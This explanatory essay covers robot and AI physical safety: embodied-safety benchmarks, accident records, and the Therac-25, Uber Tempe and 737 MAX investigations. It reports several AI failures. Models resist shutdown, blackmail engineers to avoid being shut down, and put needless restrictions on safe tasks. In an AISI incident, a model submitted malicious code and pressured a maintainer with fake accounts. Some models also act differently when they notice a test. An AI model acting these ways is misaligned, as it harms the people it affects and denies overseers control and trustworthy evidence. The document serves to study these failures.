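*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which tests models on moving scenes and on the limits of a particular robot's body, neither of which the first benchmark covered well. It has 319 written scenarios, 287 short generated videos and 164 images paired with a physical rule. In September 2025, the three leading models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1) picked the most likely injury in the written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average. Top models were right only about 74% of the time when they had to say how a proposed action would change the risk. When the scenario was a video, accuracy at recognising the risk fell by 27 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and by 40 for GPT-5.

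The researchers also asked for the last moment when a robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers differed from those of human raters by about 0.75 seconds on average. A knife moving at 250 millimetres per second, the limit OSHA applies to a robot while someone is teaching it, travels about 19 centimetres in that time.

Models did even worse on rules about the robot's own body. A typical rule lets each arm carry up to 10 kilograms, requires both arms for heavier objects, and forbids lifting anything over 20 kilograms. The model then has to point to the objects in a picture that it may pick up. Models broke the rule they were given in 38.6% to 75% of cases, and the leading models did worst on rules about the shape and type of their gripper. But after Jindal and colleagues trained a Gemini robotics model on just 200 extra examples, it had a lower violation rate than any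 of the other major models, which suggests that much of the problem was too little training on robot hardware.

Those models are now more than a year old. Google introduced Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026, along with ASIMOV-Agentic, its test of supervising models. The test also covers protective stops after hardware faults, according to Google DeepMind's *Evals*. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes the new reasoning model as the company's safest for robots so far, based on tests of whether it follows safety constraints and notices people. Google also found that the model stopped a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work only once the area was clear.

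In the model card, however, Google DeepMind tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work, which includes any setting where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. Its examples are healthcare and transport, but slicing an apple next to somebody also fits the description. The company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares its semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, because none of them is a perfect barrier on its own.

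### Recognising a hazard and acting anyway

Other researchers have let models plan and act. *SafeAgentBench* (2024) gave language-model agents household tasks in a simulated home, including openly hazardous ones. Even the best agents of the time struggled to refuse the hazardous tasks, and using a more capable language model improved planning but hardly improved awareness of safety. Hundt and colleagues' *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024), whose title gives its conclusion, also covered social dangers. It tested models on home assistance, rescue, facial expressions and how close a robot should come to a person.

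Refusing violent orders wouldn't prevent every danger, because harmless requests can also end badly. *A Framework for Benchmarking and Aligning Task-Planning Safety in LLM-Based Embodied Agents* (2025) gives the example of an agent that is told to "cook some food", succeeds, and leaves a fire hazard behind. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) argues that in such cases the robot needs to remove the hazard and finish the job instead of just stopping.

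*Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) gives the most direct comparison between what models recognise and what they do. It tested twelve recent models on 91 hazardous tabletop scenes in a physics simulator. In one, the robot is told to close a microwave while a cat sits in the path of the door. No task could be completed safely, so the robot should have declined them all. The models' standing instructions described the robot and said that the home was real, but didn't mention safety.

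The researchers first showed each model the scene and asked whether carrying out the instruction would be risky. Ten of the twelve models classified more than 87% of the hazardous instructions as risky. The researchers then gave the models control of the arm. With the plainest wording of each instruction, the models refused in 28.9% of runs across all the models, caused the harm in 37.5%, and failed at the task in the rest.

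| Model | Called the instruction risky when asked | Refused when in control | Caused the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 23.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6% | 12.8% | 63.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.5% | 8.4% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 92.7% | 3.3% | 2.9% |

These figures from Chang and colleagues pool three rewordings of each instruction, which changed the overall harm rate by at most three points. Qwen3-VL-235B has the lowest harm rate because it failed at nearly every task. GPT-6 Luna is one of the cheaper and faster models, so a robot maker might well choose it. It labelled almost every instruction risky and then caused harm in most of its runs.

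The models may often go ahead because they don't recognize that their actions will cause harm. In 48.7% of the harmful runs, their notes never mentioned the victim or the hazard. In another 16.3%, they noted a danger, tried to work around it and still did the harm. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, put medicine within a baby's reach while "staying clear of the baby". The models wrote these notes after choosing their actions, so the notes may not accurately record what led to the choice. But the harm rates fit the same explanation. Models caused harm in 49.7% of runs when only the image showed the danger, and in 25.2% when the original instruction put it in words. Poisoning scenes, in which the robot only sets down a closed bottle in the wrong place, had the highest rate, 61.1%.

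If the models can recognize the danger but overlook it during a task, a reminder should help. Telling them in one sentence that the people, babies and animals in the images were living beings cut the harm rate from 37.4% to 30.4%. Asking for brief reasoning before each action made almost no difference. The main runs included no list of safety rules, so they show how the models behave by default. A constitution might do better than one sentence, but it would have to make the model check for the hazard.

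Vision-language-action models, which produce movements directly, did less harm because they could seldom do the tasks. When the researchers trained one of them, π<sub>0.5</sub>, on demonstrations that contained no hazards, its harm rate rose from 19.0% to 34.6%. It had become better at the movements without learning when not to make them. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) found a related change inside such models. Before robot training, a simple classifier could use the model's internal activity to separate harmful from harmless instructions almost perfectly. After training, the classifier was less accurate, especially when an instruction only implied the harm.

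A robot could avoid all these failures by refusing every request, so some benchmarks also measure excessive caution. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has 1,632 tasks with six possible responses: go ahead, refuse, ask for clarification, go ahead under stated conditions, recover from a failure, or call a person. Slicing the apple calls for conditions, such as waiting until the owner's hands are off the board. To get credit, a model must choose the right response, identify the hazard and propose a workable next step. The best of the sixteen models, Claude Opus 5.5, did all three for 56.1% of single images and 61.5% of image sequences.

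It never went ahead with a forbidden goal, but it put needless restrictions on 49.2% of the safe single-image tasks. An owner facing that many objections would have a strong incentive to switch the checks off. The marking was also lenient on tasks that needed conditions, because Cui and colleagues accepted an answer that covered half of the conditions in the reference solution. If the reference for the apple were "slice slowly" and "wait until her hands are clear", a plan that only slowed the blade could pass.

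### Orders to switch off

The argument that a fixed goal gives a machine a reason to resist shutdown has been tested once on a physical robot. In Palisade Research's *Technical Report*, a language model controlled a robot dog that was supposed to patrol a room. Pressing a large red button in the room would shut the dog down at its next action. When the model saw a person press the button, it sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown made this less common but did not eliminate it in simulated trials.

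*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter and colleagues, 2026) is the published version of the software experiments that Thorstad discussed. Models consistently obeyed an instruction to allow shutdown less often when it was in the system prompt, the standing text that a developer writes, than when it was in the user's message. A robot's designer would naturally put a permanent rule about the off button in the system prompt, since the owner can't be expected to repeat it with every request. Some models interfered with shutdown in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly instructed not to.

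### Whether stated values govern conduct

Designers might hope to train good judgement into the model instead of listing rules. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), using fictional dilemmas in which earlier models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 had done so in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's own summary of the same title. Training older Claude models to give people sound advice about ethical dilemmas cut their own misbehaviour on this test to about zero. Training them directly on cases like those in the test also improved the score, but the improvement did not extend to separate audits.

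Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that training on answers that included ethical reasoning cut the blackmail rate from 22% to 3%, while training on the same answers without the reasoning cut it only to 15%. This suggests that a robot's training should explain why it must keep a blade away from hands, so that it also takes care with hot pans and medicine bottles. But the models in these experiments handled text and did not control a robot arm.

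The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that during a cyber-security test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says the conditions were deliberately permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters off. AISI found no resulting harm. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the institute reviewed 122 runs of seven models and also found unsanctioned behaviour by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol.

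In October the institute published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, in which it replayed the scenario. Telling Claude Mythos 5 that the target was a real and unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Yet when the researchers asked the model separately about such an attack, it often said that attacking would be harmful. Chang and colleagues found the same gap between judging a scene and acting in it, although here the model was writing code and had much longer to consider its actions. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also remarked more often that they were in a test, which makes it harder to tell how they would behave outside one. For the kitchen robot, this means a manufacturer can't establish safety by asking the planner questions, because even excellent answers about knives may be a poor guide to where it will move one.

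### What a moving arm adds

Tests that ask a model about a picture leave out most of what makes a robot dangerous. Nothing in the picture moves while the model answers. On a real robot, even a correct "stop" has to reach the motors, and the arm travels some distance before it comes to rest. The grip can also slip, or the camera can lose sight of a hand behind an object.

Tests in simulators include movement but simplify physical contact. In the simulator that Chang and colleagues used, objects are rigid, and their temperature, contents and damage aren't modeled. The test therefore defines harm as a dangerous arrangement of objects, such as a tissue box resting on a lit burner. It can't show whether the box would catch fire, or distinguish a light touch from a deep cut. Every hazard was also in view from the start, and 88% of the models' safety refusals came before the arm moved. The test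 therefore doesn't show how quickly a robot would notice an owner who reaches for a slice halfway through the job, or how quickly it could stop.

A failure in simulation is therefore more informative than a success. If a planner makes the simulated door hit the cat, better motors won't prevent the same plan from hitting a real cat. A planner that avoids the simulated cat could still hit a real one if the animal moves or the robot brakes late.

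The number of trials also limits what a test can show. Suppose the robot injures its owner with probability *p* each time it slices an apple. The chance that *n* independent trials all end without injury is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls below 5% once *p* exceeds roughly 3/*n*. After 300 harmless trials, the tester can be 95% confident only that the risk is below about 1%. For someone who eats an apple a day, a 1% risk would mean three or four injuries a year. To show with the same confidence that the risk is below one in 10,000, the tester would need about 30,000 trials without injury, in kitchens and with people like those the robot will meet.

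## Records of people killed and injured by robots

Factories have used robots since 1961, and employers and government agencies have recorded many of the accidents. About 5 million robots now work in factories, according to an International Federation of Robotics figure cited in The Robot Report's *5 million robots are now at work in factories worldwide* (2026). Almost all the accident records come from factories. They usually show who was hurt and how badly, but seldom why the robot moved.

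### Deaths in the United States

The main US count of robot deaths comes from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research agency. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports 41 deaths, drawn from the national census of fatal work injuries, which is based on death certificates, medical examiners' reports, news stories and government investigations. The census had no code for robots, so Layne searched its short descriptions of each death for words such as "robot", "cobot", "driverless" and "exoskeleton", then read the matches and kept those in which a robot had played a part.

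| Circumstance | Deaths (of 41) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The robot was stationary, not mobile | 34 | 83% |
| The robot struck the person while moving under its own power | 32 | 78% |
| The death occurred in manufacturing | 32 | 78% |
| The description mentions maintenance | 24 | 58.5% |
| The description mentions a robot cell, cage or light curtain | 10 | 24.4% |

The figures for maintenance and cages are minimums, since a short description can easily omit these details. Maintenance appears in 42% of the descriptions from 1992–2004 and 73% of those from 2005–2017, but the rise may partly reflect more detailed descriptions, since the share that named the type of robot also rose, from 53% to 91%. Seventeen descriptions specified the maintenance work, and in twelve of them the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. A similar job at home would be wiping apple juice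 off a kitchen robot's camera, and few owners would think to switch the robot off first.

NIOSH had published a much higher figure of 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015 in October 2017. That count used the same census, according to ISHN's *NIOSH announces new robotics research center* (2017). Layne's period contains the whole of the earlier one, so at least 20 of the 61 deaths are missing from his total. He doesn't mention the earlier figure. He discarded cases in which the word "robot" appeared but the robot had nothing to do with the death, which may explain some of the gap. NIOSH has since adopted his figure in *Robotics in the Workplace*. Layne thinks he probably missed some deaths, because his search left out words such as "manipulator".

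OSHA's *Accident Search Results* are a rougher source for later years. For the keyword "robot", they list 20 accidents between January 2019 and February 2024 and mark nine as fatal. One of those nine workers died of natural causes, which shows why Layne read his matches before counting them.

### Injuries that people survived

*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identified 77 robot accidents in the severe injury reports that OSHA received from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, with 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, with 27 injuries, mainly fractures of the legs and feet. The paper calls for guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual extremities. A sensor scanning the floor around the kitchen robot's base would detect the owner's legs but not her fingers on the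 chopping board.

Insurance claims show mostly milder injuries. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) confirmed 1,076 of 2,399 possible cases after three people reviewed each one. In 85% of the confirmed cases, the worker needed only medical care or missed no more than seven days of work. Open wounds and bruises were the most common diagnoses, while amputations were so rare (fewer than five) that the paper grouped them under "all other". The two studies differ so much because this one included any injury that led to a claim, while the other started from severe injuries.

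Many of the Ohio injuries had little to do with a robot's movements. Overexertion, such as straining a back while lifting robot parts, accounted for 21% of claims, and falls, slips and trips for another 11%. The robot had no power in 19% of claims. Suresh and colleagues classed 76% of the claims as involving collaborative work with a robot, but their category covered assembly, material handling, inspection and welding, which conventional factory arms also do, so the percentage doesn't show that robots designed to work beside people are especially dangerous.

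Service robots hardly appear in these data. Ohio had 158 claims from the service sector, but 98 of them came from agency staff working in manufacturing. Health care and social assistance, which includes the work closest to that of a household carer, had 12 claims in twenty years.

The number of claims fell by 51% over the period, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards may have helped. That's plausible, but the number could also have fallen because fewer people worked near the robots.

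Figures from other countries are less complete. The industrial supplier MSC Direct summarises a study of 369 accidents to robot operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019. In more than half, the worker was trapped under or between parts of the robot, and a third were impacts or collisions. In Ohio only 13% of claims involved a worker caught or compressed by equipment, perhaps because the claims included so many minor injuries.

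### How people came within reach

Layne dates the first robot death in the United States to 1979, when an arm that retrieved parts struck a worker at a car plant. The robot kept working, and nobody found the victim for 30 minutes. Investigators published far more about a death in July 1984. *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) describes it as the first publicly documented case.

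The victim was a die-casting operator with 15 years' experience who had finished the robot manufacturer's training course less than three weeks before. He entered the robot's working area while it was running, probably to clear scrap metal off the floor with an air hose. The safety rail had gaps of about 81 and 48 centimetres at its ends, so he may have walked in through one of them. The company had installed a steel "safety pole" inside the area to stop the arm if it swung out of control. The back of the robot pinned him against this pole and stalled, but it kept pressing on his chest. A colleague heard the air hose hissing for 10 to 15 minutes before coming to check. Co-workers tried to move the robot with its hand-held controller but failed. The director of manufacturing then freed the operator with a controller from another robot. The operator died five days later.

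Sanderson and colleagues concluded that the main cause may have been the man's own behaviour, because his training course and his colleagues had warned him to stay out. Their evidence points at least as strongly to the equipment. Colleagues had seen him inside before, so his entry was a clear case of reasonably foreseeable misuse, and the pole created the gap that trapped him. CDC (1985), the US public health agency's report on the accident, noted that neither he nor the other workers seemed to recognise the pole as a hazard. Sanderson and colleagues recommended against such poles and proposed software that reverses the robot when it meets an obstruction. A kitchen worktop could act like the pole, and even a slow arm could injure the owner if it trapped her there and kept pushing.

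In 2015, a driverless forklift killed a 45-year-old worker at a water-bottling plant in Washington State. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, by Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, describes the investigation, which was part of a NIOSH programme for studying deaths at work. The forklift had stopped and sounded an alarm because its sensors detected an object in its path. The worker apparently reached under the raised forks to remove a piece of plastic. He was outside the sensors' field of view and hadn't pressed the emergency stop. Once the plastic was gone, the forklift restarted automatically and the forks came down on him. A sticker on the machine warned workers to stay clear of the forks, according to the insurance news site Claims Journal, and the plant later bought long-handled cutters for removing plastic from a distance.

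The designers had made the forklift resume work when its sensors no longer detected an obstacle, but someone could still be in danger when the sensors detected nothing. Nothing in the account suggests a broken part, so this is closer to a misspecified goal than to a fault. Investigators have also traced deaths involving other automated systems to software design. A kitchen robot with the same rule as the forklift might stop because a tea towel covers its scanner, then start slicing again as soon as the owner leans under the arm and pulls the towel away.

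Other workers have died after someone ordered a restart. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* describes a 2018 case in which a 63-year-old worker adjusted a sensor, asked the operator to restart three robots, and watched two complete cycles. During the third, the worker stepped into one robot's area and its arm came down, fatally striking the worker. The Korean journalist 설 (2026), in *작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동…40대 노동자 사망*, reported a death at a food factory in September 2026. Staff had stopped a robot that stacks goods on pallets, dealt with a problem and told everyone to leave, then restarted it without noticing that a contractor in his forties was still inside. He died four days later, and the police and the labour ministry are investigating.

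Sanderson and colleagues had earlier found similarities between the 1984 death and four in Japan. All five victims were experienced workers who had bypassed a safety measure to go in and fix a problem. In each case the robot struck the worker from behind and crushed him against other equipment. Five deaths are a small sample, but Layne's much larger one also includes many workers struck by a robot during maintenance. Factory rules on guarding and on locking off the power address this danger directly. They would be much harder to apply in a home, where the owner stands beside the robot so that it can hand her things.

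### Humanoid robots and the public

Recent accidents in China involved spectators rather than trained workers. On 12 November 2025, a humanoid robot kicked a five-year-old girl in the face during a kindergarten visit to a science museum in Xiangyang. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches. In 紫牛新闻's *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026), a museum official said that a contractor's employee was operating the robot and misjudged the safe distance. The girl's family had repeatedly asked for the operator's training records, the robot's operating logs and an investigation report, but nobody had provided them.

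The contractor confirmed that the robot came from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree, according to 中国新闻周刊's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026). The same article describes two later accidents. In February 2026 a humanoid about 1.6 metres tall left its planned path at a shopping centre in Chengdu and knocked over and bruised an elderly spectator. In June another kicked a boy in the stomach during a martial-arts show in Urumqi. None of the three venues had put a solid barrier between the robot and the audience. An amusement park manager told the magazine that the industry has no common safety standard, so precautions depend on each operator.

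According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536*, the boy's mother said he wasn't seriously hurt, and the cause of the kick remains unknown. The magazine also doesn't explain why the robot in Chengdu left its path. A drifting sensor, an operator's mistake or tampering could each have caused the same movement.

Databases can also introduce errors. *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026), an AI-generated summary for the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), attributes the girl's injury to the robot's "autonomous or semi-autonomous behavior". The museum said a person was controlling the robot. A researcher who relied on the summary might count an operator's mistake as a software failure.

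### Missing hours and missing causes

Accident records don't show how dangerous robots are, because they don't include how long people spend within a robot's reach. Worldwide installations of industrial robots rose from about 50,000 a year in 1993 to 400,000 in 2017. Over nearly the same years, Layne found seven to nine US deaths in each period of five or six years. Deaths per robot may well have fallen, but many of those robots were in other countries. A rate per robot also doesn't measure people's exposure, since a factory robot has nobody near it most of the time. Sanderson and colleagues cite an early Swedish rate of one accident for every 40 robots in 1977, which doesn't account for exposure either.

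Suppose people spend 20 hours a year within reach of a factory arm, mostly to maintain it, and a kitchen robot's owner spends 20 minutes a day beside it, or about 120 hours a year. If each hour carried the same risk, a kitchen robot would injure six times as many people per year as a factory arm. The risk per hour beside a kitchen robot could be lower, because its arm can be lighter and slower, or higher, because it holds a knife and its owner has no training, and factory statistics don't measure this difference.

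The records also leave out what caused the robots to move. Layne coded the type of robot, whether it could travel, whether it struck the person under its own power, and whether anyone was maintaining it. He had no category for a software error, a badly chosen goal or an unauthorised change to the program. In Ohio, each claim has a description of one to three sentences. Reviewers couldn't tell in 33% of cases whether the robot had power, or in 55% whether it was in a cage. Descriptions that short are unlikely to show that someone had changed the program. The injury classification used in Ohio has a category for violence by other people, but a coder could apply it to a robot accident only if somebody had discovered that a person made the robot attack.

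The absence of tampering from these tables is therefore weak evidence that tampering has never killed anyone. Let *r* be the probability that a death caused by tampering would be recorded as such. Finding no such death in the records multiplies the odds that one occurred by 1 − *r*. If investigators examined the software after every death, *r* might be 0.9, and the odds would fall by 90%. If they rarely examine it, *r* might be 0.05, and the odds would fall by only 5%.

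This does not make tampering a likely explanation for the deaths already on record. In the cases investigators described in detail, the robot was carrying out its ordinary program and a person was in its path. But most of Layne's cases appear to involve traditional industrial robots, and his data stop in 2017, before language models began planning robots' actions. Investigators of future accidents could raise *r* by preserving the robot's logs and comparing the checksums of its safety settings. Even if the checksums matched, investigators would still need to examine the planner and the rest of the software.

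## Investigations of deaths caused by automated systems

Factory accident records seldom explain why a robot moved. Investigators learned much more about three other automated machines that killed people: a radiation machine, a self-driving test car and an airliner. In each case, software controlled something dangerous near people and the designers expected a human to step in if it went wrong, although none of these machines resembles a kitchen robot. Investigators did not blame an intruder in any of the three cases.

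### The Therac-25 radiation machine

The Therac-25, built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), treated cancer with electrons for shallow tumours and X-rays for deeper ones. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam. In electron treatment, magnets spread the beam to a safe intensity. In X-ray treatment, the electrons struck a target to produce X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter evened them out. The filter absorbed so much of the X-rays that the machine needed about 100 times the current used in electron treatment. If that current reached a patient without the target and filter in the way, the dose would be enormous. A third turntable position held only a mirror and a light, which showed the operator where the beam would fall.

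The Therac-25 had a sound objective, to deliver the dose a doctor had prescribed, but its safeguards were inadequate. Leveson and Turner explain in the standard account, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), that the earlier Therac-20 had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, which kept the beam off unless the equipment was in place. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. Its 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors, on the grounds that testing had reduced them and that programs don't wear out. It also put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the figure.

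In March 1986, an operator of a radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron, a common slip because most treatments used X-rays. She corrected the letter and finished within eight seconds, about as long as the machine took to set its magnets. For most of that time, the program did not register changes to the beam type. The turntable moved to the electron position, but other settings stayed at their X-ray values. The software did not check whether they matched, and the screen showed that the beam was ready.

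When the operator switched on the beam, the machine paused and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual didn't explain. It also showed that the patient had received 6 of 202 units of radiation, but the dose was actually so high that it had overwhelmed the sensors. The operator pressed a single key to continue, as she normally did after a pause. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when the beam came on again. She couldn't see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. Later simulations put his dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, against a prescription of 180. He died five months later.

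It was reasonable for the Tyler operator to press the key, given what she knew. She had been told in training that the machine's many safety mechanisms made an overdose virtually impossible. A therapist at another clinic told investigators that the machine displayed about 40 low-dose malfunctions on some days. The owner of a kitchen robot that stopped 40 times a day for shadows would likewise learn to press "resume" without looking.

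Three weeks later, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within the month. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with her to recreate the error and found that it depended on how fast she typed. AECL's engineers couldn't reproduce it until Hager told them to type faster. An experienced operator was more likely to trigger the overdose than a beginner, and a tester who worked carefully through the menus might never have seen it.

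A different error caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The program used a number to record whether it still had to check the turntable, with zero meaning that no check was necessary. On each pass the program added one to this number, but stored it in a single byte, which can't hold a value above 255. On every 256th pass the number returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator gave the "set" command just as the number returned to zero, and the beam came on while the turntable was still in the position meant only for the light. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. He already had terminal cancer, and died in April of complications related to the overdose.

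The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, gave six known overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Three patients died from the overdoses or their complications. A fourth died of cancer, but would have needed a hip replacement because of the radiation had they lived.

Some of these overdoses were probably avoidable. After the second, in Hamilton, Ontario, a consultant to the clinic recommended a device that would measure the turntable's position independently of the computer, and Canadian regulators asked for one too. AECL didn't fit it, and four more patients received overdoses. The company had blamed a small switch, although it couldn't make the switch fail, and announced that its redesign had improved safety by at least five orders of magnitude. This claim was one reason the staff in Yakima didn't suspect the machine when a patient developed unexplained burns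 that December.

AECL's final plan, in July 1987, corrected the known errors and added the independent measurement, along with a hardware circuit that cut off the beam after a single excessive pulse. An official at the US Food and Drug Administration wrote that his agency couldn't be certain it had found every software problem, but was confident that the new features would prevent catastrophic results even if some remained.

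The best evidence for that view comes from an older machine, the Therac-20, which contained the same error that caused the Tyler deaths. At the University of Chicago, its fuses and breakers tripped up to three times a week whenever a new class of students began typing in unusual ways, and these protective circuits kept the beam off each time. A physicist traced the problem to the shared error only after he heard about Tyler. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, concludes that the safety of software depends on the equipment it controls. A planner that has worked well for years on a kitchen robot with an enclosed slicer could therefore be dangerous on one that holds an open knife.

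Leveson and Turner worked mainly from lawsuits and regulators' files, and couldn't examine how AECL had developed or managed the software. They warn against naming a single cause. AECL's slow response to the first reports probably mattered as much as either programming error.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

In 2018 Uber was testing a self-driving Volvo sport utility vehicle on a mapped route in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. On the evening of 18 March, the car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk.

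According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 metres ahead, but the software failed to predict where she was going. It based its predictions partly on an object's category. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane and that an unknown object would stay where it was. It assigned no destination to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, though it could infer from the person's movement that they were crossing if the category stayed the same. Whenever the category changed, the software discarded its record of where the object had been.

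| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
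| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 43 miles per hour. Uber had programmed it not to brake for the first second of any emergency. The company worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason, and the pause gave the software time to confirm the hazard or the employee time to take over. But the car didn't warn the employee when the pause began. After the pause, the software could brake hard only if braking within Uber's limits would avoid the collision altogether. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gently, even though harder braking might have made the impact less severe. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

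A rough calculation from the NTSB figures suggests that Uber's limits on braking mattered more than the one-second delay, the best-known detail of the crash. When the software detected the emergency, the car was moving at 19.3 metres per second and was about 22 metres from the pedestrian. A car that slows at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. On that road the Volvo could slow at about 9 metres per second squared, enough to stop in 20.7 metres. Uber allowed only 7, which requires 26.6 metres, and also limited how quickly the braking could increase. If the car had braked at once but kept to both limits, it would still have hit her at about 35 miles per hour. With immediate full braking it might just have stopped in time, ignoring the moment that brakes take to respond.

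Recognising earlier that the pedestrian was crossing would have helped much more. The car was about 50 metres away 2.6 seconds before impact, and constant braking at 4 metres per second squared, well within Uber's limit, would have stopped it in time.

The board named the employee's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She had looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash, and her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. An attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The board also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators badly and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that usually works. This tendency is predictable, so a designer who relies on constant human attention needs some reason to expect it, yet Uber had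 reduced the number of employees in each car from two to one.

The Volvo's own emergency braking was a second safeguard, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies said that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might interfere, and that nobody had designed the brakes to prioritize between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, so the real result might have been worse. Even so, the simulations suggest that the simpler system Uber disabled would have done better than Uber's own.

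Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its category changed and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when it couldn't avoid a collision. Uber also made Volvo's emergency braking available during automated driving. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the board that the new software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact.

The kitchen robot could likewise classify its owner's hand as a hand, then a dishcloth, then a hand again as her sleeve moves. If each change erases the record of the hand's movement, the robot may never predict that she is reaching for the board. Waiting one second before reacting, to rule out false alarms, would then give the knife more time to reach her. Experience alone might not reveal either problem, as Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash.

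### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with larger engines than earlier 737s had, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. The company added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the aircraft feel like the previous model, so that pilots wouldn't need new simulator training. When the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too large, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It operated only in manual flight with the flaps up.

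The aircraft had two sensors to measure that angle, but MCAS responded to only one. The Indonesian accident report on the first crash listed this reliance on a single sensor among nine contributing factors, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019). MCAS also reset at the wrong time. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* explains that it should have reset once the angle returned to normal, but it reset when the pilots adjusted the stabiliser, so their correction allowed it to push the nose down again. The forklift that killed a worker in Washington State had a similar flaw, because it resumed work on a signal that didn't mean the danger had passed.

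Boeing had underestimated the effects of an unwanted MCAS activation. It classed one as a "major" failure, not a "hazardous" or "catastrophic" one, so it didn't have to carry out the detailed analysis that might have exposed the dependence on one sensor. Its pilots tested a stabiliser movement of 0.6 degrees in the simulator, but MCAS could command 2.5 degrees at low speed. Engineers discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed pilots would fully correct each one. The flight manual and pilot training didn't mention MCAS.

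On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX flew from Denpasar to Jakarta with a newly replaced sensor that read 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem, then used two switches to cut power to the stabiliser motor and completed the flight. Their written report didn't mention the switches or the stall warning that had lasted the whole flight.

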